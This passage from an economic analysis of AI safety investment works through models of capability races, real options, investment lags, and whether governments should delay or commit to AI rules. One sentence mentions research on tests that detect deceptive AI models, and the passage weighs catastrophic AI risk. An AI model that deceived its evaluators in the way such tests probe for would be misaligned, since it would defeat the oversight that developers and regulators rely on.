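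Developers might avoid such a race by agreeing to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a slowdown if their competitors joined in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why this is difficult. In its model, two companies each advance until they choose to stop for good, and further progress risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If the risk is high enough and each company sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If the news travels too slowly, a company that stopped would fall behind before its rival responded, so both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

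In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of the fastest possible progress in capabilities. Disaster is possible only when the most capable system is ahead of that knowledge. The companies can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by keeping capabilities level with safety. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own system improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's system improves.

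The outcome depends on the rate of disaster that a race would create, averaged in a way that reflects how much companies care about future profits:

- If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.
- Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

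With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a rate of 0.9, where both companies would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival always races does slightly worse than if it had kept racing.

Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so their rivals may not know how far they have got. In a version of the model where rivals detect progress only after a delay, a company that secretly breaks a pacing agreement can build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before anyone reacts. If g is 0.5, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed development. A longer delay therefore makes breaking the agreement more attractive. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay. At some intermediate levels of risk, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough,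 and at high levels it can last whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, monitor their internal work. A law requiring such access might do the same. If so, leaving that law unsettled could prolong a capability race, although a settled law without the requirement would not help. The model is little help in understanding safety investment, because in it safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the companies do.

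### If safety work also helps a company compete

The argument for delaying safety depends on a developer losing little to rivals by waiting. If some customers buy only from developers with strong safeguards, a developer that waits could lose them. In the worked example, the developer would start the safety project now if this loss exceeded about 36% of the project's value.

The outcome of the race described by Armstrong and colleagues also depends on this assumption, because each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. If safety slowed teams only half as much, the same calculation would double the level they chose, and the two teams that chose 0.5 would take full precautions. If safety work made a team faster, no team would have a reason to skimp on it.

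### If safety and capability work are hard to separate

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 suggests that a developer sometimes cannot sell a capability widely without safeguards. If the developer in the worked example could not sell its new model under either rule without completing the safety project, the two projects would become one. The combined project would cost $200 million and be worth $310 million under the strict rule or $200 million under the lenient one. Investing now and waiting would each yield $55 million on average, so even a tiny rivalry loss would make the developer start both immediately.

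The developer would prefer to keep the projects separate, because it could then build the model now and decide on the safety work later, for an average profit of $95 million. Competition therefore brings forward only the safety work that a developer needs for a release. That may include misuse filters, but probably not the format of an Illinois audit report.

Safety and capability work can also compete for the same researchers and chips. For example, a computer cluster that is testing one model cannot train the next. When the two compete, a developer in a capability race gives up more by doing safety work, and it may postpone even safety work that it would want whatever the rules turn out to be.

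### If the safety work is useful under every rule

The case for waiting also assumes that the value of a safety project depends on the rule. General safety work, such as protecting a model's weights, is useful whatever the law requires, so unsettled rules give a developer little reason to delay it. Competition may still reduce this work, which includes the precautions in the race model. A developer might delay its audit preparations because it does not know the rules, and cut its safety research because it fears losing the race. Both decisions would appear as low safety spending, but settling the rules would remove only the reason for delaying the audit preparations.

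### What happens if legislators settle on a lenient rule

Suppose legislators ended the uncertainty tomorrow by choosing the lenient rule. The safety project would be worth $20 million and still cost $100 million, so the developer would cancel it. While the rule was unsettled, there was at least an even chance that the developer would do the work next year. Expected spending on the safety project would fall from $50 million to zero, while the capability project would go ahead with a profit of $80 million.

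A settled rule leads to the safety investment only if it makes the work worth more than it costs. A certain value of $120 million, the project's average under the two rules, would have justified the investment. Choosing the lenient rule removes the uncertainty but also lowers the expected strictness, and in this example the lower strictness has the larger effect.

A federal law that overrides state AI laws could have a similar effect. If Congress replaced Illinois's audits with a simple duty to disclose risks, developers would know what they had to do, and most would have no legal reason to keep preparing for the audits. Some might continue if they expected a later Congress to tighten the law, but then they would still be uncertain how long the lenient rule would last.

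## The case that uncertain rules bring safety investment forward

Safety work can take longer than the notice a law gives, and a developer that is not ready when the law takes effect may have to stop selling. The arguments for delay depend on a developer being able to wait for legislators to decide and then comply without loss. Unsettled rules may even be a reason to start early, for instance if legislators are likely to copy the first developer to act.

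### Losing sales through a late start

In the worked example, the safety project earned $20 million on average if the developer invested today and $60 million if it waited. Suppose the work takes a year, and the strict rule bars the developer from selling its model until the work is finished. If starting late costs the developer $100 million in sales, waiting earns only $20 million under the strict rule and nothing under the lenient one. The average falls to $10 million, so the developer does better by investing today. The two choices earn the same on average when starting late costs $80 million.

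The cost of starting late depends on how much notice the law gives. Suppose the developer loses $10 million for every month it cannot sell. If the strict rule took effect at once, a developer that had yet to start a 12-month project would be unable to sell for a year and would lose $120 million. Four months' notice would reduce the loss to $80 million, the break-even figure, and with any more notice the developer would wait. Illinois gave developers almost six months to prepare for most of its act and almost 18 months for the audits, so on these figures neither deadline would justify starting before the law passed.

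The cost of being late removes the reason to delay, but it does not show that uncertainty speeds up investment, because a developer that was sure of the strict rule would also start today. Uncertainty can itself speed up an investment if the developer can stop partway. Suppose it can pay $30 million today for the first year's work and $70 million next year to finish. Under the lenient rule, it stops and loses only the $30 million. Starting today then earns $45 million on average, and waiting earns the same if a late start costs $30 million. Without the option to stop, a late start would have to cost $80 million for the two choices to break even.

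A wider gap between the possible rules can then make an early start more attractive. Suppose a late start reduces the project's value by 40%. If the project were certain to be worth $120 million, starting today would be $20 million better than waiting. If it is equally likely to be worth $220 million under a strict rule or $20 million under a lenient one, the average is still $120 million, but starting today is $29 million better. The advantage grows because the developer can drop the project if the rule is lenient, but would lose more by being late if the rule is strict.

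This argument depends on a company's right to stop. *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags* (2000) uses a simple model to show that the length of the lag doesn't change a company's plan if the company can't stop. A company that can stop may begin cautiously. According to *A Model of Sequential Investment* (1998), companies facing long lags and very unpredictable prices may carry out an exploratory first stage even when conditions don't yet justify the second.

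### How long the lag has to be

The best-known version of this argument is *Investment Lags* (1996), by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange. The paper models a company that decides to enter a market, starts producing some years later, and can leave if the price has fallen. In their calculations, with a six-year lag, the company enters at a lower price under moderate uncertainty than under no uncertainty.

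Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found an error that affected all of their numerical results. They had confused the yearly volatility of the price with its spread at the end of the lag. The table gives some of the corrected prices at which the company enters when entering costs as much as one year's production.

| Volatility (s) | Entry price with no lag | Entry price with a six-year lag |
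|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 0.1 | 1.243 | 1.146 |
| 0.2 | 1.405 | 1.145 |
| 0.32 | 1.586 | 1.112 |
| 0.71 | 2.221 | 1.031 |

Uncertainty raises the entry price, and at a volatility of 0.2 the six-year lag removes about two thirds of that increase. But the entry price never falls below its level without uncertainty. Sødal calculates that, at the moderate volatility Bar-Ilan and Strange had emphasized, this would require a lag of more than 12 years, which he considers unlikely for such a cheap project. Few safety projects would take nearly that long, so with lead times, uncertainty probably still delays safety investment, but by less.

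Later models still find that a long lag can reverse the effect. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model so that he could solve it exactly. He found that uncertainty reduces investment when the lag is short, but when the lag is long enough, investment rises with uncertainty up to a point and then falls. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that uncertainty can also speed up a project if the company can recover enough of its money or if the project's value is growing fast enough.

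An electric utility must meet whatever demand its customers create, somewhat as an AI developer must comply with whatever rule arrives. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modeled such a utility and found that uncertainty makes it build later and larger when a power plant takes one year to build, but slightly earlier and smaller when a plant takes eight years. Uncertainty might likewise lead a developer with a long compliance project to start earlier with a more modest version.

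These models assume that the company knows the odds, but AI developers can only guess at the odds of a federal AI law. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) models an investor who does not know the odds and plans for the worst plausible case. If the delay between investing and earning revenue is long enough, or the odds are unclear enough, this investor waits longer than the standard theory recommends, because the project might lose value before it earns anything. For rule-specific safety work, the worst case is that the strict rule never arrives.

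### Policies that change in jumps

The values in the trigger-ratio formula drift gradually, but tax rates usually stay the same for years and then change by a large amount, as Hassett and Metcalf (1994) point out in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*. In the published version, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) find that more uncertainty delays investment when tax policy drifts, but when policy jumps, it can make companies invest sooner and can raise total investment.

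The difference arises because a policy that drifts can always become a little better or a little worse, so a company that waits may get better terms. When a policy jumps between two levels, a company that already has the better terms cannot improve them by waiting and may lose them.

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and is worth $105 million to the developer, and the government pays 20% of the cost. Investing today earns $25 million. If there is an even chance that the subsidy will end by next year, waiting earns $15 million on average, so the developer invests today. Now suppose the subsidy has not started but has an even chance of starting by next year. Investing today earns $5 million and waiting earns $15 million on average, so the developer waits.

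In both cases the developer responds mainly to the expected change in the subsidy. If the subsidy were certain to end, waiting would cost $20 million instead of $10 million, so doubt about its future weakens the incentive to invest early. A project worth only $85 million shows the effect of variation alone. A steady 10% subsidy would never make it profitable. If the subsidy were instead 20% half of the time and zero otherwise, the average would be the same, but the developer would invest as soon as the 20% rate was available.

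A legal protection can work the same way. For example, a legislature might protect developers from some lawsuits if they pass an outside audit. If lawmakers might later close the protection to new applicants but let existing holders keep it, developers without it would hurry to qualify. But if repeal would remove everyone's protection, the threat of repeal would make the audit less valuable and give developers a reason to hold off on it.

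Sudden changes in AI policy, such as the June 12 export directive, do not always speed up investment. In Stokey's model, companies pause before a sudden tax change because they know its date and lose little by waiting. A developer is in a similar position shortly before a vote on a bill. A developer has more reason to invest quickly if it already receives support that could end at any time.

### Learning through research and pilots

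A developer can find out which law passes by waiting, but it often has to do research to find out whether a safety technique works. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) shows how this difference can affect investment. In its model, a company pays for a project bit by bit and receives a known payoff at the end, but does not know how much the project will cost to finish. If the expected cost changes whether or not the company invests, greater uncertainty makes it wait, because the cost may fall on its own. But if the company can discover the cost only by investing, greater uncertainty makes it more willing to begin.

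When only investing reveals the cost, and ignoring interest, the company should go ahead as long as:

expected remaining cost < payoff × (1 + s²/2)

Here s measures how unpredictable the cost is. For a payoff of $100 million, the limit is $108 million if s is 0.4 and $132 million if s is 0.8. The company may start a project whose expected cost exceeds its payoff, because it can stop if the early results are bad.

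A developer can invest in research to learn whether a test catches a deceptive model, but no amount of spending on a safety programme will reveal whether Congress will choose a strict or a lenient law. Uncertainty about safety techniques can therefore bring research forward, while uncertainty about the law still favours waiting. Even technical uncertainty may favour waiting if other laboratories publish their results, because a developer could then learn from them for free.

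Crouzet and Eberly propose that their theory explains why American companies' spending on research and development (R&D) is steadier than their other investment. In quarterly data since 1950, private investment in equipment and buildings has a correlation of 0.73 with the ups and downs of the economy, compared with 0.45 for R&D. These correlations are consistent with the theory but do not test it directly.

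Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, explains the steadiness differently. A company can buy more machines, but to add to its knowledge faster it has to expand its research, which usually means hiring scientists and buying equipment. Because hiring and dismissing people is expensive, uncertainty makes the company reluctant to change its research budget, so it makes smaller increases and smaller cuts than it otherwise would.

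If Bloom is right, unsettled rules would make a developer slower to expand its safety research, but also slower to cut it. In his simulations, this effect almost disappears if small changes in research cost little and only large, rapid ones are expensive, and he notes that there is little evidence on whether this assumption is right. The effect may also be weaker for staff who can switch between projects, which may be how Anthropic expanded its safeguards team so quickly before releasing Fable 5.

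A developer can also run a small pilot and postpone the main investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares waiting, running a pilot and deploying fully when a company is deciding whether to adopt AI while the technology improves. Greater uncertainty about future progress makes waiting and pilots more valuable, but not immediate full deployment, because a company that has fully committed can no longer avoid the bad outcomes. Tewari, who works at an AI investment firm, models technical rather than legal uncertainty, but the comparison also applies to a safety programme.

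Uncertainty does not by itself justify a pilot, because it also makes waiting more valuable. Tewari shows that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns adds more value to its later decision than the pilot costs. In the worked example, suppose a pilot audit would teach the developer's staff enough to cut the cost of doing the full safety project next year from $100 million to $70 million. The developer would use that knowledge only under the strict rule, so the pilot is worth up to $15 million. If the strict rule could take either of two equally likely forms and the lessons applied to only one, the pilot would be worth half as much.

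A company can reduce this risk by building something it can adapt. In one of Tewari's illustrations, an early AI system that captures only 20% of later technical progress has negative value, and a pilot is the best choice. If the system captures 80%, deploying it at once is best. An incident log that can produce reports in any state's format has a similar advantage over one designed for Illinois alone.

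### Customers who pay for safety

Some safety work is profitable whatever legislators do, because customers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. One might be a travel agency whose chatbot could damage its reputation by giving bad legal advice about a cancellation. The supplier chooses how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

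Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits, because a business that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The supplier, however, may spend too little. Suppose some extra training would cost the supplier $10 million and save its customers $15 million. Together they would gain $5 million, but if the supplier could recover only half of the saving through higher fees, it would lose $2.5 million.

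Tsoy's formulas imply that the shortfall can be large. In one case, the businesses pay flat subscriptions, do some safety training themselves and have as much bargaining power as the supplier, which must quadruple its training data to make the data twice as useful to them. The supplier then chooses only a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profit. An enforced minimum standard would raise safety, but a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

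Uncertain rules neither delay this spending nor bring it forward, because the travel agency wants a reliable chatbot today. The chance of future fines would increase the spending by making accidents more expensive, but that effect comes from how strict the agency expects the rules to be. In Tsoy's model, a business that had to choose its training before it knew the fine would respond only to the average fine, however wide the range of possible fines.

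Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that hurt the business using the system and become rarer with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risks. A business such as a travel agency has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Customer demand therefore explains work on reliable chatbots better than it explains research on deception or dangerous abilities.

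### Investing early to shape the standard

A developer may be able to influence a rule while it is still under debate. Legislators who want to require audits might copy one that already works, and rivals would then have to rebuild theirs to match. Tewari lists influence over standards among the things a company may give up by waiting.

Suppose that building the safety system today gives the developer a 50% chance of setting the format of the strict rule, and that setting the format would win the developer $200 million from slower rivals. The strict rule has only a 50% chance of being adopted, so the expected gain is $50 million. Investing today then earns $70 million on average, compared with $60 million for waiting. A working system might also persuade legislators that the strict rule is practical. If it raised the chance of that rule from 50% to more than 70%, investing today would be better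 than waiting even without the gain from rivals.

This incentive exists only while the rule is unsettled, because a developer can no longer influence the format once legislators have fixed it. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, show that more uncertainty can strengthen the incentive to move first. In their model, two companies compete to invest first, but each also benefits when the other invests. More uncertainty can raise the value of leading more than the value of following, in which case the leader has to invest sooner to keep its place. An audit method could fit this model if auditors found one method easier to work with than several, because the developer that introduced it would then gain when others adopted it.

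A developer may not push for the standard that reduces harm most. It gains if the standard requires a method that is cheap for it and expensive for its rivals, and it may try to convince legislators that a weak audit is enough.

### Which kinds of investment speed up

Lead times and the chance to shape a standard mostly bring forward the work needed to comply with specific rules that legislators might adopt. Neither gives a developer much reason to study deception by AI models unless a law seems likely to require that research. Temporary subsidies could support either compliance work or general safety research, depending on what the government pays for. The clearest reason to start general safety research early is that a developer has to do the research to learn what works. But that reason depends on technical uncertainty, which would remain even if Congress settled the law.

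Several of these incentives would speed up capability investment at least as much. In the worked example, investing in the capability project today matches waiting if a late start would cost only $10 million under the lenient rule. For the safety project, a late start would have to cost $80 million under the strict rule. Large data centres can take years to build, so a developer that waits for the law to be settled may be late with its next model as well. Training a new model also reveals things about its abilities that the developer could not learn by waiting.

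The possibility of sudden policy changes may favour capability even more. A developer that can sell its models freely today has a reason to release the next one soon, in case a licensing rule is suddenly introduced. If it hopes that a future law will subsidize audits or shield audited companies from lawsuits, it also has a reason to postpone its audit. The chance to shape a safety standard instead favours investment in safety, because training a larger model would do little to persuade legislators to copy a developer's audit.

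## The case for governments to wait and keep their options open

A government deciding whether to regulate AI also holds a real option. It can pass a law now, or wait and perhaps learn more about what AI systems can do and whom they harm. Passing a law that is hard to undo uses up this option, much as a developer uses up its option when it pays for an audit that no law ends up requiring. But the harm the government wants to prevent may also be hard to undo, and the government has to consider this, while a developer can mostly ignore it.

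### Quasi-option value

Economists first developed this argument for decisions about land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner does not mind risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

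Suppose a road through a forest would bring $10 million of benefits this year. After that, it is equally likely to bring another $60 million or, if the forest turns out to be precious, to cause a loss of $40 million, so the average later benefit is $10 million. A planner who looks only at averages expects $20 million from building now and $10 million from building next year, and so builds now. But if the planner will know the forest's value by next year, waiting is worth $30 million on average, because the planner can then build only if the road would bring the $60 million. The quasi-option value is $20 million, the difference between this $30 million and the $10 million the planner had expected from waiting.

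A positive quasi-option value does not mean that the planner should wait. If the road's first-year benefits were $25 million, building now would be worth $35 million and waiting still only $30 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that another economist confused the quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative.

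### Sunk compliance costs and permanent harm

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a policy that has sunk costs and prevents irreversible damage. The sunk costs are a reason to wait, since the policy may prove unnecessary, while the risk of irreversible damage is a reason to act now, since next year may be too late. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that the reason to wait is often stronger in environmental policy, partly because governments find it hard to change course. He re-examines this result for damage that becomes irreversible at a tipping point, which is closer to the worst fears about AI.

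Money spent on audits and reporting systems because of an AI rule may be impossible to recover. The harm from AI can also be permanent. For example, if someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose a rule would cost developers $10 billion that they could not recover. There is a 40% chance that a new type of AI system is dangerous, in which case it will cause $5 billion of harm a year for six years unless the rule is in force. The regulator will know in a year whether the system is dangerous. Adopting the rule now prevents $12 billion of harm on average, for a net benefit of $2 billion. If the regulator waits, it will adopt the rule only if the system is dangerous, preventing $25 billion of harm at a cost of $10 billion. Waiting has an average net benefit of $6 billion, so the regulator should wait.

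This assumes that a late rule still works. Suppose instead that, if the system is dangerous, there is some chance that the harm becomes permanent during the year and no later rule can prevent the rest. The more likely this is, the less waiting is worth. If the chance exceeds two thirds, the regulator should act now.

| Chance that the harm becomes permanent | Waiting ($ billion) | Acting now, all costs sunk ($ billion) | Acting now, half of costs recoverable ($ billion) |
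|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the last column, developers can recover half of their costs if the regulator repeals an unnecessary rule. In that case, the regulator should act now if the chance of permanent harm is more than one in six.

The size of a possible disaster matters most when waiting could make it unavoidable. If the harm after the first year were $100 billion instead of $25 billion, waiting would still be $4 billion better as long as a late rule could prevent that harm. But with a harm of $100 billion, the regulator should act now if the chance of permanent harm were above about 11%.

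### Three ways to keep the option open

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that legislators should hold off on new AI statutes until they see where problems arise. He thinks they can wait because existing law already covers much of what AI companies do. He counts over 500 federal rules, standards and similar documents that bear on AI, and also points to consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination cases.

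Early AI laws offer some support for his view. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, found that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, was more than 100 pages long but never used the words "generative" or "large language model". They also describe how American regulators narrowed the development of nuclear power. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven" reactor designs, and the industry settled on a type that was not considered the most promising for safety or efficiency even at the time.

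Rinehart's argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. He says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but in the example above, detecting the danger is useful only if the regulator can still act on it.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that governments should avoid overregulating now, but argue that governments that do nothing will lack good options later. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting workable legal powers take years. They want governments to start this work immediately because AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years.

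The example shows why preparation could be valuable. Suppose the regulator needed two more years after discovering the danger to hire staff and write the rule. The rule would then prevent only $15 billion of harm, and waiting would be worth $2 billion on average, no more than acting now. Preparation that removed this delay would be worth $4 billion. Winter and Bullock go further, saying governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money to keep their options open. That conclusion holds only if the stakes are as large as they suppose and the extra money still improves the government's choices.

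Their first priority is information, so they favour public disclosure of safety policies and confidential reports to a federal agency, followed by independent audits. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They also want federal protection for employees who report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law. California's frontier-model law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks.

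A government with more power to regulate might use it too readily. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also decided against recommending broader emergency powers, which a government could use to punish its opponents. But they warn that an unprepared government may respond to a sudden danger with clumsy, excessive rules. The June 2026 export-control directive, which led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone, may be an example.

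In a Harvard Kennedy School paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat regulation itself as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They nevertheless advise policymakers to err on the side of caution, because the harm from AI could be close to existential. A government following this advice might adopt a modest rule early, then expand or drop it as evidence arrived. This approach works best when little of the compliance cost is sunk, as in the last column of the table. A reporting duty, for example, is easier to abandon than a rule that has already led companies to cancel a data centre.

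All three proposals value flexibility, but they would lead a government to do different things this year. Under Rinehart's proposal, it would pass no new AI statute. Under Winter and Bullock's, it would require reports and build up its agencies. Gibson and Tang's reasoning could justify substantive safety rules, provided the government kept reviewing them.

### What a government learns by waiting

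The example assumed that the regulator would know everything within a year. Whether this is realistic depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases in which a planner learns independently of the project from cases in which only the project provides the information. Botanists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If drilling is the only way to learn, the case for some early development is stronger.

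Models of AI adoption reach different conclusions for the same reason. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so sectors should switch gradually, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

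Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot give it up. The damage in each affected sector is between one and five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. The more capable technology should be adopted more slowly only when the potential damage is large.

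In this example, a government that delayed a law for a year would learn almost nothing from the passage of time alone. A year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of disaster only from 20% to about 19%, and after 20 such years it is still about 8%.

The model also gives weak support for holding back regulation. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so without intervention they adopt the technology too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest sector-specific taxes, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe elsewhere. The government would have to act early to preserve society's option to avoid the technology.

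*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that society discovers harm only by using AI. In its two-period model, the chance of noticing in the first period that AI is harmful equals the share of possible uses in which it has been adopted. Suppose full adoption brings benefits of $10 billion a year and, if AI is harmful, damage of $30 billion a year. The table shows how much adoption a planner should allow in the first year, ignoring interest.

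| Chance that AI is harmful | If use teaches nothing | If use teaches and adoption is reversible | If use teaches and adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the planner can reverse adoption, a year of full use is worth the risk even when AI is expected to do more harm than good that year. At a 45% chance of harm, the expected loss in the first year is $3.5 billion, but the planner has a 55% chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining $10 billion in the second. If adoption is permanent, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner adopt AI more slowly, to find out more before committing fully. A slightly pessimistic planner, who would otherwise have refused, allows some use in order to learn.

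Both models describe part of the problem. A developer or government agency can test whether a model helps people break into computers without releasing it to the public. Gans considers such testing less suitable where the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, as when students start using AI for assignments. Learning from public use is least attractive for catastrophic risks, because the first clear evidence of the risk might be the catastrophe itself.

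If AI adoption is reversible, a government that prepares to limit the damage has less need to learn from rapid adoption, because discovering harms early is less valuable when there is less harm to avoid. Gans gives cybersecurity, social security and tools against misinformation as examples of such preparations.

### Limited trials before release

Society may be able to learn from the use of an AI system without exposing everyone to its risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) proposes a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

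The first users in a trial may provide most of the information. In one version of the model, if a trial with a million users were certain to reveal the danger, a trial with 250,000 would have a 50% chance of revealing it. A developer would choose a larger trial than the regulator would, because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people and tends to be more optimistic about the risks.

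Making developers pay for the harm they cause would not fully solve this problem. An optimistic developer expects to pay little and so takes too much risk, and a developer may be unable to pay for a very large disaster. A tax set in advance would have to correct for each developer's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator cannot observe, and developers would pretend to be worried to get a lower tax. The regulator can avoid this difficulty by limiting the size of the trial, because it can set the limit using its own estimate of the risk.

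Regulators already use similar trials elsewhere. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test financial products on small groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Authorities have also restricted self-driving cars to certain areas and conditions while they gathered data.

The proposal depends on being able to stop a trial. A developer can do this by withdrawing a chatbot from 250,000 users, but not if it has given them the model's weights. Guerreiro and colleagues also say that trials on a global scale would require large public investment in computing and expertise, so a government that had not prepared might be unable to run them.

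### What the government's option costs developers

Rinehart concedes that companies experience the regulator's real option as regulatory uncertainty. A government that waits can therefore lead developers to wait too. In the regulator's example, waiting was $4 billion better than acting when the harm could not become permanent. Waiting would remain better only if a year of unsettled rules cost developers and the public less than $4 billion, including the cost of delayed products and postponed safety work.

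In Pindyck's environmental model, a government has a reason to wait if it can't recover the costs of a policy. But he had argued in 1990 that a government wanting more investment should offer stability and credibility. A government that keeps its options open may find it harder to make promises that companies believe.

Rinehart argues that a badly designed law passed to provide certainty could be worse than no law. A new law may also provide little certainty. New York rewrote its frontier-model law within months of enacting it, and the EU postponed part of the AI Act six days before the deadline. These examples show that early laws can be unstable, but not that developers would have faced less uncertainty without them.

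The burden on developers also depends on how the government keeps its options open. Under a fixed duty to report serious incidents, developers know what they must do now, and the government gets information it can use later. But Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models count as "frontier", so that the definition can keep up with the technology. They cite a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold quickly. But legislators had probably added the $100 million figure to assure start-ups that the law would not apply to them, and a threshold that an agency can change offers less assurance.

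A government could also promise not to regulate for a fixed period, which would give developers certainty but give up the option to act. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it would have replaced state laws with nothing, and because Congress, which enacted only 27 laws in 2023, would probably not have reversed it soon. They would rather Congress decide what federal policy should be before overriding state laws. This keeps more options open but leaves developers unsure how long the state laws will last.

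## The case for governments to commit early

If a government is free to change its rules later, companies can't be sure it will keep its promises, and they consider this when they decide what to build. If developers doubt that a safety rule will last, they may never do the work it requires, and the government's flexibility then leaves the public less safe.

### Why a government may abandon its own best plan

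Time inconsistency is a government's incentive to abandon a policy later, even though announcing it was the best choice at the time. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. Once people have built houses there, the best the government can do is pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses. If the government could commit to never building dams or levees, people would not build there and it would not have to pay for them.

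Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but always allowing copying would discourage inventors. Governments therefore promise protection for a fixed number of years, even though they will later have a reason to break the promise.

In a version with two years, the best plan for next year's rule satisfies:

direct effect of a slightly stricter rule + (its effect on this year's investment × the value of that investment to the public) = 0

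A government that waits until next year to choose a rule ignores how companies' expectations of that rule affected this year's investment, because that investment has already happened. It chooses the same rule as a government that commits this year only if companies do not respond to the rule they expect, or if their response doesn't matter to the public.

The government in this model looks ahead and knows exactly what its policies will do. Kydland and Prescott argue that policy still fails because nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected earlier decisions. This can happen even if companies can't predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the government will respond to events.

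An AI safety rule could fail because the government may be tempted to withhold the promised reward once developers have finished the work, or to drop the requirement if they have not started. This lack of commitment can reduce safety investment by making developers uncertain about the rule. It can also do so without any uncertainty, if developers are sure the government will give in and therefore expect a lenient rule.

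### When the government withholds a reward

Hold-up is a company's fear that the government will change the terms once the company has spent money it can't recover. Suppose a safety project costs a developer $100 million and prevents $200 million of harm to the public. The government promises a $130 million tax credit when the work is finished. Once it is, the public gains $70 million if the government keeps its promise, but $200 million if it pays nothing. A developer that foresees this does not start, and the public gains nothing. The developer would invest immediately only if it thought it had more than about a 77% chance of being paid.

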